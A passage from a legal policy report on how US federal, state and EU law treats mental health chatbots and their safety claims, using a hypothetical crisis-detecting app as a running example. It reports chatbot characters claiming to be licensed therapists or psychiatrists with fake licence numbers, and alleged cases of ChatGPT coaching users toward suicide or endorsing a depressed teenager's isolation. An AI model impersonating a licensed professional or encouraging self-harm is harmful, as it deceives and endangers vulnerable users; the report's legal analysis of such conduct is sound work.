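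These were about the plainest false statements in the field, since no chatbot holds a therapist's licence. The difficult question is who made them. The companies can say that a user invented the character and that everyone sees an on-screen notice that it is fictional. The coalition answered that the companies host and promote the characters and supply the model that generates their words. That August, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened an investigation into whether Meta and Character.AI had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools.

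The FTC took its most visible step a month later, on 11 September 2025, when it announced that it was sending orders for information to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand reports from companies without accusing them of anything. The FTC reported that its three commissioners voted unanimously to issue the orders.

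The orders covered companion chatbots and focused on children and teenagers. Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* lists the topics, which include how the companies test for harm before and after release, make money from users' attention, and use advertising and other statements to tell parents about a product's abilities and risks. Companies had 45 days to respond, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. The FTC could use the answers to compare what each company told parents with the company's own test results, which outsiders cannot do.

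More than a year later, the FTC does not appear to have published a report on the answers or brought a case based on them. DLA Piper (2025) had expected the inquiry to lay the groundwork for future policy or enforcement. Such studies often take years, and the agency may be using the answers in investigations it hasn't announced. The inquiry also left out the small companies that sell purpose-built mental health chatbots, so even if the FTC published everything, a parent couldn't learn from it whether an app like the example app has been tested at all.

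### State suits over "safe" chatbots

States have gone further than the FTC. In December 2025 a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others to demand better safeguards for vulnerable users, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). The next month Kentucky sued Character Technologies, alleging that its app targeted children and led to self-harm, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Pennsylvania has also sued the company.

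On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it named the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. News From The States reported that the complaint opens with a picture of ChatGPT's parental control page and the words "Built with safety in mind", followed by the state's reply, "Not so".

Florida's legal test is close to the FTC's. A deceptive act is one "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, to the consumer's detriment". In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General (2026) accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring the public that ChatGPT is safe, falsely claiming adequate safety testing, and failing to warn about dangers such as encouraging self-harm. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a company acts wilfully if it should have known that its conduct was deceptive. A state can therefore seek substantial penalties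 for a first offence, which the FTC usually can't.

Some of the statements Florida complains about are easier to challenge as deceptive than others. OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission" expresses a purpose, and "Built with safety in mind" describes the designers' intentions, much like Wysa's "designed to be clinically safe". OpenAI can argue that a bad answer from ChatGPT disproves neither statement. Its messages to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers are more concrete, as is its alleged claim of adequate testing, which a court could check against the company's internal records.

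Florida's evidence that ChatGPT is unsafe is uneven. Its account of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT at length, relies on allegations in his parents' 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI. The state also cites a study that tested a group of chatbots on a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month. The chatbots supported the plan 90% of the time, but that figure is for the whole group and doesn't show how often ChatGPT did so. Florida doesn't need a failure rate to show that OpenAI left out a risk it knew about, but it would need stronger evidence to prove that "safe" was false for most users.

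Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice and coaching people towards suicide, while Arizona says it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. Arizona's attorney general presents the state's case as one of deception in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition draws on lawsuits by bereaved parents.

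OpenAI says it has built protections for teenagers that reduce their exposure to self-harm content, and that outside experts review its policies and the model's behaviour.

Some states want more than changes to advertising. Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation, plus another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). Florida asked a court in September to halt ChatGPT's development while its case continues. Its more modest request is more relevant to safety claims. Florida wants an order preventing OpenAI from continuing to misrepresent ChatGPT as safe, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

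*ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) reports that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had ruled on any of these state suits against OpenAI or found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. The most useful ruling so far comes from a private case that Megan Garcia brought against Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son's death. One of her claims was under the same Florida deception statute that the state is now using against OpenAI. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including that one, and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a trial.

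The free speech question matters less when a state challenges a company's own advertising. The Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech, so a court can decide whether the word "safe" was deceptive without deciding whether a chatbot's replies are speech. A broad claim that the product itself is dangerous would face the free speech defence directly, which is one reason to bring these cases under consumer protection law.

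The question in these suits is whether a company can call a general-purpose chatbot safe, and none of them depends on a specific promise to detect a crisis. "Safe" is harder to define than "recognises a crisis". A state suing over a crisis-detection claim could test it by sending the product a few hundred messages and counting the crises it missed.

### How federal AI policy affects the FTC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of FTC investigations begun under President Biden, and of existing FTC orders, to find any that unduly burden AI innovation. That December the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. In 2026 the FTC also rescinded a Biden-era policy that required health apps to warn users when their medical data had been breached, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach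 Notification Rule*.

The FTC still pursues false claims about what AI products can do. It finalised the Workado order a month after the Action Plan came out. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over false claims about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". Rytr's case was different, because the FTC had objected to what customers might do with the tool. A case over a false crisis-handling claim would look much more like Workado's than Rytr's, so federal policy does not seem to prevent one. The administration's attempts to override state AI laws also mostly target laws written for AI, not general bans on deception.

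### The example app

The example app's advertisement reads "24/7 emotional support that recognises a crisis and gets you help". This claim is almost certainly material because it concerns safety and might lead a worried customer to choose the app.

"24/7 emotional support" is easy to defend if the service rarely goes down. "Recognises a crisis" is an express, unqualified factual claim. Reasonable users would expect the app to catch most, though not all, crises, including ones where the user never types the word "suicide". Before running the advertisement, the maker therefore needs results from tests on the kinds of messages its own users send. Leaving out a number gives the maker little protection. Investigators could try to disprove Workado's 98% figure, but even without a figure, the substantiation rule would let them ask the example app's maker what tests it had done.

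The claim "gets you help" has the same weakness as the nasal strip claim, because many readers would expect more than a helpline number. The maker could fix this by writing "shows you a helpline number" in the same sentence. The notice in its terms that the app is not for emergencies would do little to correct that impression, because few people read the terms and the notice contradicts the headline.

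If the maker has no test results, the advertisement is probably deceptive under section 5 today, even if the FDA would never treat the app as a device. The FTC could order the company to stop making the claim and to keep evidence for future claims. A state could also seek penalties.

### Where deception law runs out

A regulator can act on an unsupported claim before anyone is hurt, as the FTC did with Workado, but it has to notice the claim first. The suits against OpenAI followed reports of deaths. An app with a few thousand subscribers may never attract regulators' attention. Only its maker knows which crises the app missed, and sometimes the maker doesn't know either.

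Orders bind only the companies they name. Workado's competitors can learn from its order, but they don't have to send the FTC any evidence. OpenAI made a similar argument when it told Levy that it wanted policies covering "the entire AI industry — not just one company". OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying this, but it is right that nine states suing one firm won't set a testing standard for the rest. A large settlement can still have wider effects. After Meta agreed in August to new child-safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement, it quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

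A company may also lack the money to pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, according to Moen, and a small app maker would have even less money.

Deception law is weakest when a company makes no claims. If the example app's maker deleted "recognises a crisis and gets you help", it would no longer need evidence for those words, but the app would handle a crisis just as it did before. A regulator could still argue that not disclosing a known danger is a deceptive omission. It could also use the ban on unfair practices, which requires no false statement but does require substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Florida has made both arguments in its case against OpenAI. Proving that a chatbot caused such an injury is much harder than asking a company for the evidence behind its advertisement.

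## State laws on AI therapy and companion chatbots

A company can often avoid liability under deception law by making weaker claims, but since 2025 several states have passed laws that apply to mental health chatbots more directly. Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont reserve therapy for qualified people. Tennessee and Colorado forbid companies to present software as a therapist, and Nevada does both. Utah allows mental health chatbots but puts duties on their makers. New York, California and a few other states require companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol. No state appears to require a company to prove that its chatbot can recognise a crisis before advertising that it can.

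### Therapy only by professionals

Under Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law on 1 August 2025, nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly includes therapy by internet-based AI. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm.

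The act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. Read literally, "improve" would cover a meditation app, so the act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". The peer support exemption is for people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction, so a chatbot can't use it. Its maker has to rely on the self-help exemption, which depends partly on how the company describes the product. The department would also have to accept that interactive software counts as self-help material.

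The act also restricts licensed therapists, who may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes but may not let it make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, this bars an Illinois therapist from using software that detects when a client becomes suicidal between sessions, though legislators probably wanted to stop AI from doing the therapist's job. The FDA's advisers wanted clinicians involved with therapy chatbots, but in Illinois adding a clinician could make crisis detection unlawful.

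The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) borrows much of this wording. It took effect on 22 June, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). The act drops "improve" from the definition of therapy, so the term means diagnosing or treating. It keeps the self-help exemption and adds one for AI tools that the FDA has cleared. The state's health and human services office can investigate violations and write rules, but the act sets penalties only for breaches of confidentiality, not for offering AI therapy.

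*An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026) took effect when Vermont's governor signed it on 17 June. Its stated purpose is to protect people seeking care from psychological harm, "including death by suicide". Companies may not offer or advertise mental health services unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. The professionals who qualify include peer support providers and some unlicensed psychotherapists. A violation counts as a breach of the state's Consumer Protection Act, so both private parties and the attorney general can sue.

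Unlike Illinois, Vermont has no self-help exemption, but its definition covers only services that work through "therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions". A therapeutic decision is a final clinical determination about diagnosis or care, so a maker could argue that its chatbot falls outside the definition because it comforts people without making such determinations.

Maine's governor signed *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 13 April 2026. Orrick, a law firm that tracks AI laws, summarises it as a ban on advertising or offering therapy through internet-based AI unless a licensed professional provides the service. The act exempts approved research and interventions that the federal health department or the Medicare agency has authorised. Violations may count as unfair trade practices. Orrick says the act takes effect on 14 July, while Becker's Behavioral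 Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) gives 29 July.

### Bans on claiming to be a therapist

Tennessee has the simplest law, which takes up less than a page. From 1 July 2026, nobody who develops or deploys an AI system may advertise that it is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional (Healthcare Law Insights, 2026). Private parties can sue under the law (LexBlog, 2026). It doesn't stop a chatbot from leading a user through CBT, as long as the company doesn't call the chatbot a professional.

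Idaho passed a similar ban in the same week, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Nebraska followed on 14 April. A conversational AI service in Nebraska must tell users that it is AI and may not represent itself as designed to provide professional mental health care, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*.

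Nevada acted before any of these states. Governor Joe Lombardo signed its law on 5 June 2025, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Nevada passes law limiting AI use for mental and behavioral healthcare* (2025), and it took effect on 1 July. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from stating "explicitly or implicitly" that their AI can provide professional mental health care. The ban covers advertisements and anything a company knowingly programs its chatbot to say. It also covers calling an avatar a therapist, counselor or doctor. Slingshot AI's phrase "designed for therapy" would be hard to defend there, even though Ash tells users that it isn't a therapist.

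Nevada also bars companies from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. The ban probably doesn't cover ChatGPT, because OpenAI built it for general use, but a chatbot built to deliver cognitive behavioral therapy is much more likely to be covered. The state can sue for up to $15,000 per violation. Self-help products are exempt if they don't claim to offer professional care.

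Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) bans words in an AI system's advertising, interface or output that present it as providing psychotherapy or as equivalent to a licensed therapist. It also bans suggesting that users' data are protected like therapy records, which consumer groups had complained about in "therapist" characters. The law does not ban therapy chatbots themselves. It requires licensed therapists to take part in real time whenever AI communicates therapeutically with their clients.

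Colorado's exemption for wellness tools is the most detailed. Its list includes coaching, journaling, mood monitoring, directories of crisis resources and safety planning. To qualify, a tool must not diagnose or treat mental health disorders, and must disclose "clearly and conspicuously" that it is not a substitute for clinical care. Colorado also has an exemption for FDA-authorized products, but oddly, it too excludes anything that diagnoses or treats a mental health disorder. Few products could use it, because the FDA generally authorizes digital therapeutics to treat disorders.

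### Utah's duties and safety policy

Utah lets companies sell mental health chatbots but regulates how they behave. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), or HB 452, took effect on 7 May 2025. It covers generative AI that holds conversations like those between a client and a therapist, if the company says the chatbot can provide therapy or help users manage or treat mental health conditions. It also covers such chatbots if a reasonable person would believe they can do these things, so a disclaimer doesn't necessarily exempt a product. Scripted exercises and tools that only match people with human therapists are exempt.

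Utah requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is AI before a new user can start, when a user returns after more than seven days, and whenever someone asks. The company may not sell users' messages or health information, and can share them only in limited cases, such as with a contractor that needs them to run the chatbot. It may not use what people type to choose or tailor advertisements. These rules would have prohibited much of what the FTC accused BetterHelp of doing. Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation or go to court, where a judge can also order the company to give up the money it made.

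The law addresses crises only in an optional part, which gives a company a legal defence if it writes a safety policy and files it with the division. The policy must describe how the company involves licensed therapists, identifies foreseeable harms, and lets users report harmful conversations. It must also describe protocols for assessing the risk of harm and for responding "in real time to acute risk of physical harm". Finally, it must explain how the company tests the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards to ensure that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist.

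That standard is demanding, and it resembles the "average clinician" comparison in the FDA's discussion paper. But meeting it protects the company only against accusations of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under Utah's licensing law, such as practising therapy without a licence. It is no defence if the company breaks the chatbot law's own rules on disclosure and data, or if it faces a deception case over a false advertisement.

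The statute requires the division to accept policies but does not require it to check them or to test the chatbots. A policy must provide for regular safety reviews, but these can be internal. If the state accused a company of unlicensed practice, the company would have to prove that it had followed its policy, and the test results might be disclosed then. Until then, filing a policy shows only that a company has described a testing procedure.

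### Why counts of "bans" differ

The news report *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Becker's Behavioral Health also counts seven, five from 2026 and two from 2025, using figures from the Transparency Coalition. But Colorado and Tennessee ban only claims about the products, which remain legal. The total is five states if only bans on the service count, and at least nine if claim bans also count, since Idaho and Nebraska have them too.

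Engadget's *Illinois is the first state to ban AI therapists* calls Illinois the first state to regulate AI in mental health services, although Utah's and Nevada's laws were already in force.

| State | In force | What the law does | Enforcement | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Allows chatbots, with duties on disclosure, data and advertising | Consumer protection division, up to $2,500 per violation | Scripted exercises, matching with therapists |
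| Nevada | July 2025 | Bans the claim and products programmed to give care | State health division, up to $15,000 per violation | Self-help products |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Reserves therapy for licensed people | Professional regulation department, up to $10,000 per violation | Self-help materials, peer support, religious counselling |
| Vermont | June 2026 | Reserves mental health services for professionals | Attorney general and private suits | Approved research, FDA-authorized products that a professional recommends |
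| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Reserves therapy for licensed people | State can investigate, but no stated fine for offering AI therapy | Self-help materials, FDA-cleared tools |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Bans the claim | Private suits | Products that don't make the claim |
| Maine | July 2026 | Reserves therapy for licensed people | Unfair trade practices law | Approved research, federally authorized products |
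| Colorado | August 2026 | Bans the claim | Consumer protection law | Wellness tools with a clear disclosure |

Bans on AI therapy and bans on claims to provide it differ less in practice than they appear to, because Illinois and Nevada exempt self-help products that don't purport to be therapy. A company in either state therefore has a strong incentive to call its chatbot something else. The FDA's wellness policy creates the same incentive.

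### Companion chatbot laws

States wrote their companion chatbot laws mainly for products that imitate a friend or partner, but their definitions can also cover emotional support apps. New York's law, in force since November 2025, applies to AI designed to simulate a continuing human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers AI that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Both laws exclude customer service bots.

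State definitions of companion chatbots commonly include memory, which a chatbot also needs in order to follow up with a user at risk. A maker that adds memory for safety reasons is therefore more likely to fall under the companion chatbot laws.

The two laws require different things of a crisis protocol:

| | New York | California, SB 243 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, with referral to crisis services | Prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services |
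| Publication | Not required | Details on the company's website |
| Reports | None | Yearly to the state Office of Suicide Prevention, from 1 July 2027 |
| Evidence | No standard | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts |
| Who can sue | Attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day | Anyone injured by a violation, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

The yearly report that California requires from companies must state how many times the company referred users to a crisis service and describe its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The state will publish data from the reports.

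Colorado and Rhode Island have since passed companion chatbot laws. Colorado's HB26-1263, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 29 May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Fox and Shah, 2026, *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*). The Miami Herald's *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids* connects the law to several suicides by young people. Companies must report to the attorney general each year on their crisis protocols, and the attorney general's office will publish the data, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026). Rhode Island's law takes effect the same day and requires a self-harm protocol, repeated reminders that the user is talking to AI and, from July 2027, yearly reports to the attorney general (Nixon Peabody, 2026, *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare*).

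### What a required protocol does to a crisis-handling claim

The companion chatbot laws require safety features that companies use as selling points. A company in New York that advertises a chatbot's ability to detect suicidal thoughts and show a hotline number is mostly describing what the law already requires. Customers are unlikely to know this, and may think the state has checked the chatbot.

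A company can adopt a crisis protocol, publish it and report on it every year while its chatbot fails to detect most crises. Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 users who express suicidal thoughts in a year, and one refers 900 of them to a hotline while the other refers 300. California's report would show only the number of referrals, so a reader might conclude that the second chatbot had fewer users in distress.

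California's requirement for evidence-based methods comes closest to a test of quality, but the law doesn't define "evidence-based." A company might say it based its detector on the Columbia scale, which is well supported by evidence when a clinician asks the questions. That evidence wouldn't show that software can correctly infer the answers from a conversation about something else.

An injured user in California could have trouble proving a violation when a protocol existed but failed. The company would argue that it maintained a protocol, as the law required. The user's lawyers could answer that the law requires a protocol that refers people to crisis services when they type that they want to die. They would have the better argument if the message was explicit, but their case would be weaker if the user only hinted at suicide.

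The laws help regulators check a company's claims. Once a company has published its protocol, the FTC or a state can compare it with what the chatbot does, and a false description could itself be deceptive. Users also benefit if a company that had no protocol adopts even a basic one.

The companion laws also affect the FDA question of intended use. If every companion chatbot must detect suicidal thoughts, having a detector is weaker evidence that the maker intends a medical purpose. The maker can say that it installed the feature because New York required it, but it can't say the same about advertising the feature, which no state requires.

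### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

On 1 May 2026, the Pennsylvania Department of State and the state's medical board sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, under a law that long predates chatbots. In the department's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), they ask the Commonwealth Court to stop what they call the unlawful practice of medicine. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Applauds Pennsylvania for Enforcing Their Unlawful Practice of Medicine Laws* (2026), the state says that a chatbot posed as a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake Pennsylvania licence number. The federation and its allies had also sent their 2025 complaint about "therapist" characters to licensing boards in every state.

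The Medical Practice Act gives Pennsylvania two advantages over a state that sues for deception. It prohibits attempting to offer medical services without a licence, so the state doesn't have to show that anyone received treatment. It also lets a court issue an injunction without proof that any individual suffered harm.

Character Technologies can answer, as with the FTC complaint, that its characters are openly fictional. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) shows both the strength and the weakness of this defence. White's news organisation, Spotlight PA, got false medical licence numbers from characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI. Where a service had no ready-made doctor, the reporter wrote a description that produced one. Someone who invents a doctor knows it isn't real, but someone who chooses a ready-made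 psychiatrist and is given a licence number has much more reason to believe the claim, whatever the notice on the screen says.

The court does not appear to have ruled. Character Technologies' bankruptcy filing in October does not necessarily end the case, because the automatic pause on lawsuits generally does not apply to governments enforcing their regulatory laws.

A win for Pennsylvania would discourage companies from letting chatbots claim to hold licences, but it would do little to improve how chatbots handle crises. A chatbot that stopped claiming to be a psychiatrist could still fail to recognise suicidal users.

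### Free speech, lost access and vague wording

Therapy consists mostly of talking, so a law against AI therapy may restrict speech. Two Supreme Court decisions strengthen this objection. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), it sided with a counselor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, holding that the ban, as applied to talk therapy, regulated speech based on viewpoint.

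States can reply that the Illinois law restricts who may provide a service without favouring any opinion, and that they have long licensed therapists. These arguments may well succeed, but the outcome is uncertain until a court decides, and the Illinois definition of therapy is broad enough that it could trouble a judge. Bans on claims, such as Tennessee's, are less likely to be struck down because they cover only misleading advertising.

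Another objection is that bans deprive people of help. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada's law could prematurely deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. No chatbot maker has yet shown the FDA that it has such a treatment. The objection is stronger for future products, because the Illinois and Nevada laws, unlike those in Vermont and Rhode Island, have no exception for products that the FDA authorizes. A chatbot could therefore win FDA authorization and still be illegal in Illinois and Nevada.

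State law could soon limit the use of Limbic's Unpacked, the clinician-supervised voice agent in the FDA's TEMPO pilot. Illinois therapists may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, so Limbic would struggle to offer Unpacked there. Maine's exception for federally authorized interventions might cover it, depending on whether admission to a pilot counts as authorization.

Bans on purpose-built apps may also send people to general-purpose chatbots, which are already more popular. Users would be worse off if the banned apps handled crises better, but not if the apps were only better advertised. Legislators can't tell which is true without test results.

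The most convincing complaint about the Illinois law is that its wording is vague. "Improve" could cover almost anything, and "purport" lets a company avoid the law by changing how it describes its product. Legislators can reduce the problem by listing permitted tools, as Colorado did, although such lists become outdated as software changes. Rhode Island's health office can write rules to clarify that state's law. The Rhode Island bill drew criticism from companies and also from the state's ACLU, whose *Artificial Intelligence Use in Mental Health Care* (2026) supported regulation, citing risks such as inappropriate guidance and breaches of confidentiality, but asked legislators to amend the bill.

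### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration wants a single national policy on AI in place of different state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. It called for a proposal to Congress for a national law that would override conflicting state laws, except for child safety protections.

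An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Only Congress can override one, or a court can strike it down. States still passed therapy and companion laws in 2026, after the order. Therapist licensing laws are also difficult to challenge, because states have long controlled who may practise a health profession. If Congress adopted the child safety exception, it would protect companion laws aimed at minors, but it might not protect New York's protocol rule, which also covers adults.

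Existing federal law bars states from imposing safety or effectiveness requirements on a medical device that differ from, or add to, the federal ones. A company whose chatbot had FDA authorization could argue that this overrides Illinois's ban on AI therapy. The Supreme Court mostly rejected a similar argument in 1996 for a device cleared through 510(k), but accepted one in 2008 for a device with full premarket approval. Wellness apps can't make this argument, because the FDA sets no requirements for them.

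### The example app

The example app's advertisement reads "24/7 emotional support that recognises a crisis and gets you help". It doesn't call the app a therapist, so it would probably be legal in Tennessee, and likely in Idaho and Nebraska too. In Colorado, the maker would also have a good claim to the wellness exemption if it prominently disclosed that the app is not a substitute for clinical care. The emergency notice in the app's terms doesn't say this.

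Illinois is riskier because emotional support is arguably a service to improve mental health, and recognising a crisis sounds like assessing a patient. The maker would rely on the self-help exemption and point out that the advertisement never mentions therapy. In Vermont it would argue that the app makes no clinical decisions, but that argument is weaker if the software decides who is in crisis. Rhode Island is the least worrying of the states that reserve therapy for professionals because its law has a narrower definition and no fine.

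In Nevada, an app's programming could matter more than its advertising. The state could argue that an app that leads users through CBT for anxiety does what a therapist does, while the maker of an app that only listens and suggests a walk has a reasonable defence.

Utah would probably treat the app as a mental health chatbot, because the advertisement might lead a reasonable person to expect help with a mental health condition. The maker would have to disclose that the app is AI and follow the data rules, but it could keep the advertisement without showing the state any evidence. To use the legal defence, the maker would have to test the app and write down how it responds to acute danger.

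New York and California would probably require a mental health chatbot that remembers its users to have a crisis protocol, which would include giving users a hotline number when it detects suicidal thoughts. The maker could then truthfully say that it has the protocol the law requires. Whether the chatbot "recognises a crisis" would still depend on how many crises it misses, and neither state requires the maker to report that number.

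## The EU AI Act and medical device rules

In the European Union, a company generally needs an outside assessor's approval before selling a chatbot to treat depression, but not before selling a similar chatbot for everyday well-being. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR) determines whether software is a medical device and how strictly it must be checked. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI in devices that need an outside assessment, so most of the Act does not apply to a chatbot that falls outside the MDR.

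### When software is a medical device

Under the MDR, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as the "diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease". *Reaching the last mile* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a wooden stick, which is a food accessory when it holds an ice lolly and a medical device when a doctor uses it to press down a patient's tongue. Authorities infer the purpose from the maker's labels, instructions and advertising. The MDR does not cover lifestyle and well-being software, which the US wellness exclusion treats similarly, or most general-purpose chatbots.

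The software must also do more with data than store it, send it or run simple searches on it. This condition comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019). Representatives of the member states endorsed the guidance, but it is not legally binding. A chatbot that composes replies easily meets this condition, so disputes over chatbots are nearly always about their purpose.

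The same advice can have a wellness or a medical purpose. Advice to take a daily walk is wellness advice for the general public, but Marsfeldt and colleagues think it may count as therapy if a chatbot offers it to stroke survivors to help them recover movement. They also argue that regulators should judge a chatbot by its intended role and not by an occasional odd reply, although repeated replies outside that role could lead to a reassessment. A wellness chatbot built on a large language model could therefore be reassessed if it regularly treats users for depression.

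### Rule 11 and outside assessment

The MDR's Rule 11 sorts medical software into four classes according to how much harm a wrong decision could do:

| Class | Software it covers | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Medical software that fits none of the higher classes | The maker |
| IIa | Provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, or monitors physiological processes | Notified body |
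| IIb | The same, where a decision could cause serious deterioration or surgery, or where changes in a vital sign could mean immediate danger | Notified body, with a fuller review |
| III | Provides information for decisions that could cause death or irreversible deterioration | Notified body, with the fullest review |

A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU country designates to carry out conformity assessments, in which a maker shows that its product meets the law. For devices in class IIa or higher, the maker needs clinical evidence and a quality management system, and the notified body reviews both.

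Almost all mental health software that qualifies as a device will be at least class IIa under the MDR, according to *Digital Mental Health Technology*, guidance from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The guidance covers EU rules because they apply in Northern Ireland. If several classification rules apply, the strictest one decides the class. Rule 22 puts a therapeutic device in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how it manages the patient. A chatbot that assessed a user's depression and adjusted its own therapy accordingly might fall under that rule.

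Marsfeldt and colleagues know of no purely generative model that has obtained certification under the MDR. Prof. Valmed, the first chatbot certified in class IIb, supports decisions about diagnosis and treatment by retrieving information from a controlled set of documents, which makes its answers easier to trace than those of a purely generative chatbot.

Once a product counts as a medical device, Article 7 of the MDR bans misleading claims about its purpose, safety or performance. The maker may not attribute functions to the device that it lacks, fail to mention a likely risk, or suggest uses outside the purpose that the conformity assessment covered. The last rule would stop the maker of a certified depression app from advertising crisis detection that nobody had assessed. Article 7 doesn't apply to wellness apps that aren't medical devices.

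### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act applies to companies that supply AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline*, 2026). It bans some uses of AI, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and transparency duties on most chatbots, and places almost no requirements on systems such as spam filters. Purely rule-based software doesn't count as AI under the Act, so a scripted chatbot could be a medical device without being subject to the Act.

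Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, AI is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by certain EU safety laws, including the MDR, and needs a third-party conformity assessment. AI software in class IIa or above meets both conditions, while class I software usually doesn't. The AI Act does not change the device's class, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary of official answers on how the two laws apply together. The maker can also put the evidence for both laws into one file.

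Several of the high-risk duties would help someone checking a crisis detector. The maker must manage risks throughout the product's life and use training and test data that represent the people it is meant for. A detector sold across the EU would need to recognise despair in Finnish and Portuguese as well as English. The system must keep logs, which would let an investigator check whether it raised an alarm before a death. People must be able to oversee it, which would be difficult for a company with no staff monitoring it. The maker must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions, which comes closer to a published miss rate than anything the US states require.

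The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the term now includes a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A crisis detector fits this definition well. But the MDR does not cover wellness apps, so adding a detector to a wellness app does not make the app high-risk, however many users depend on it.

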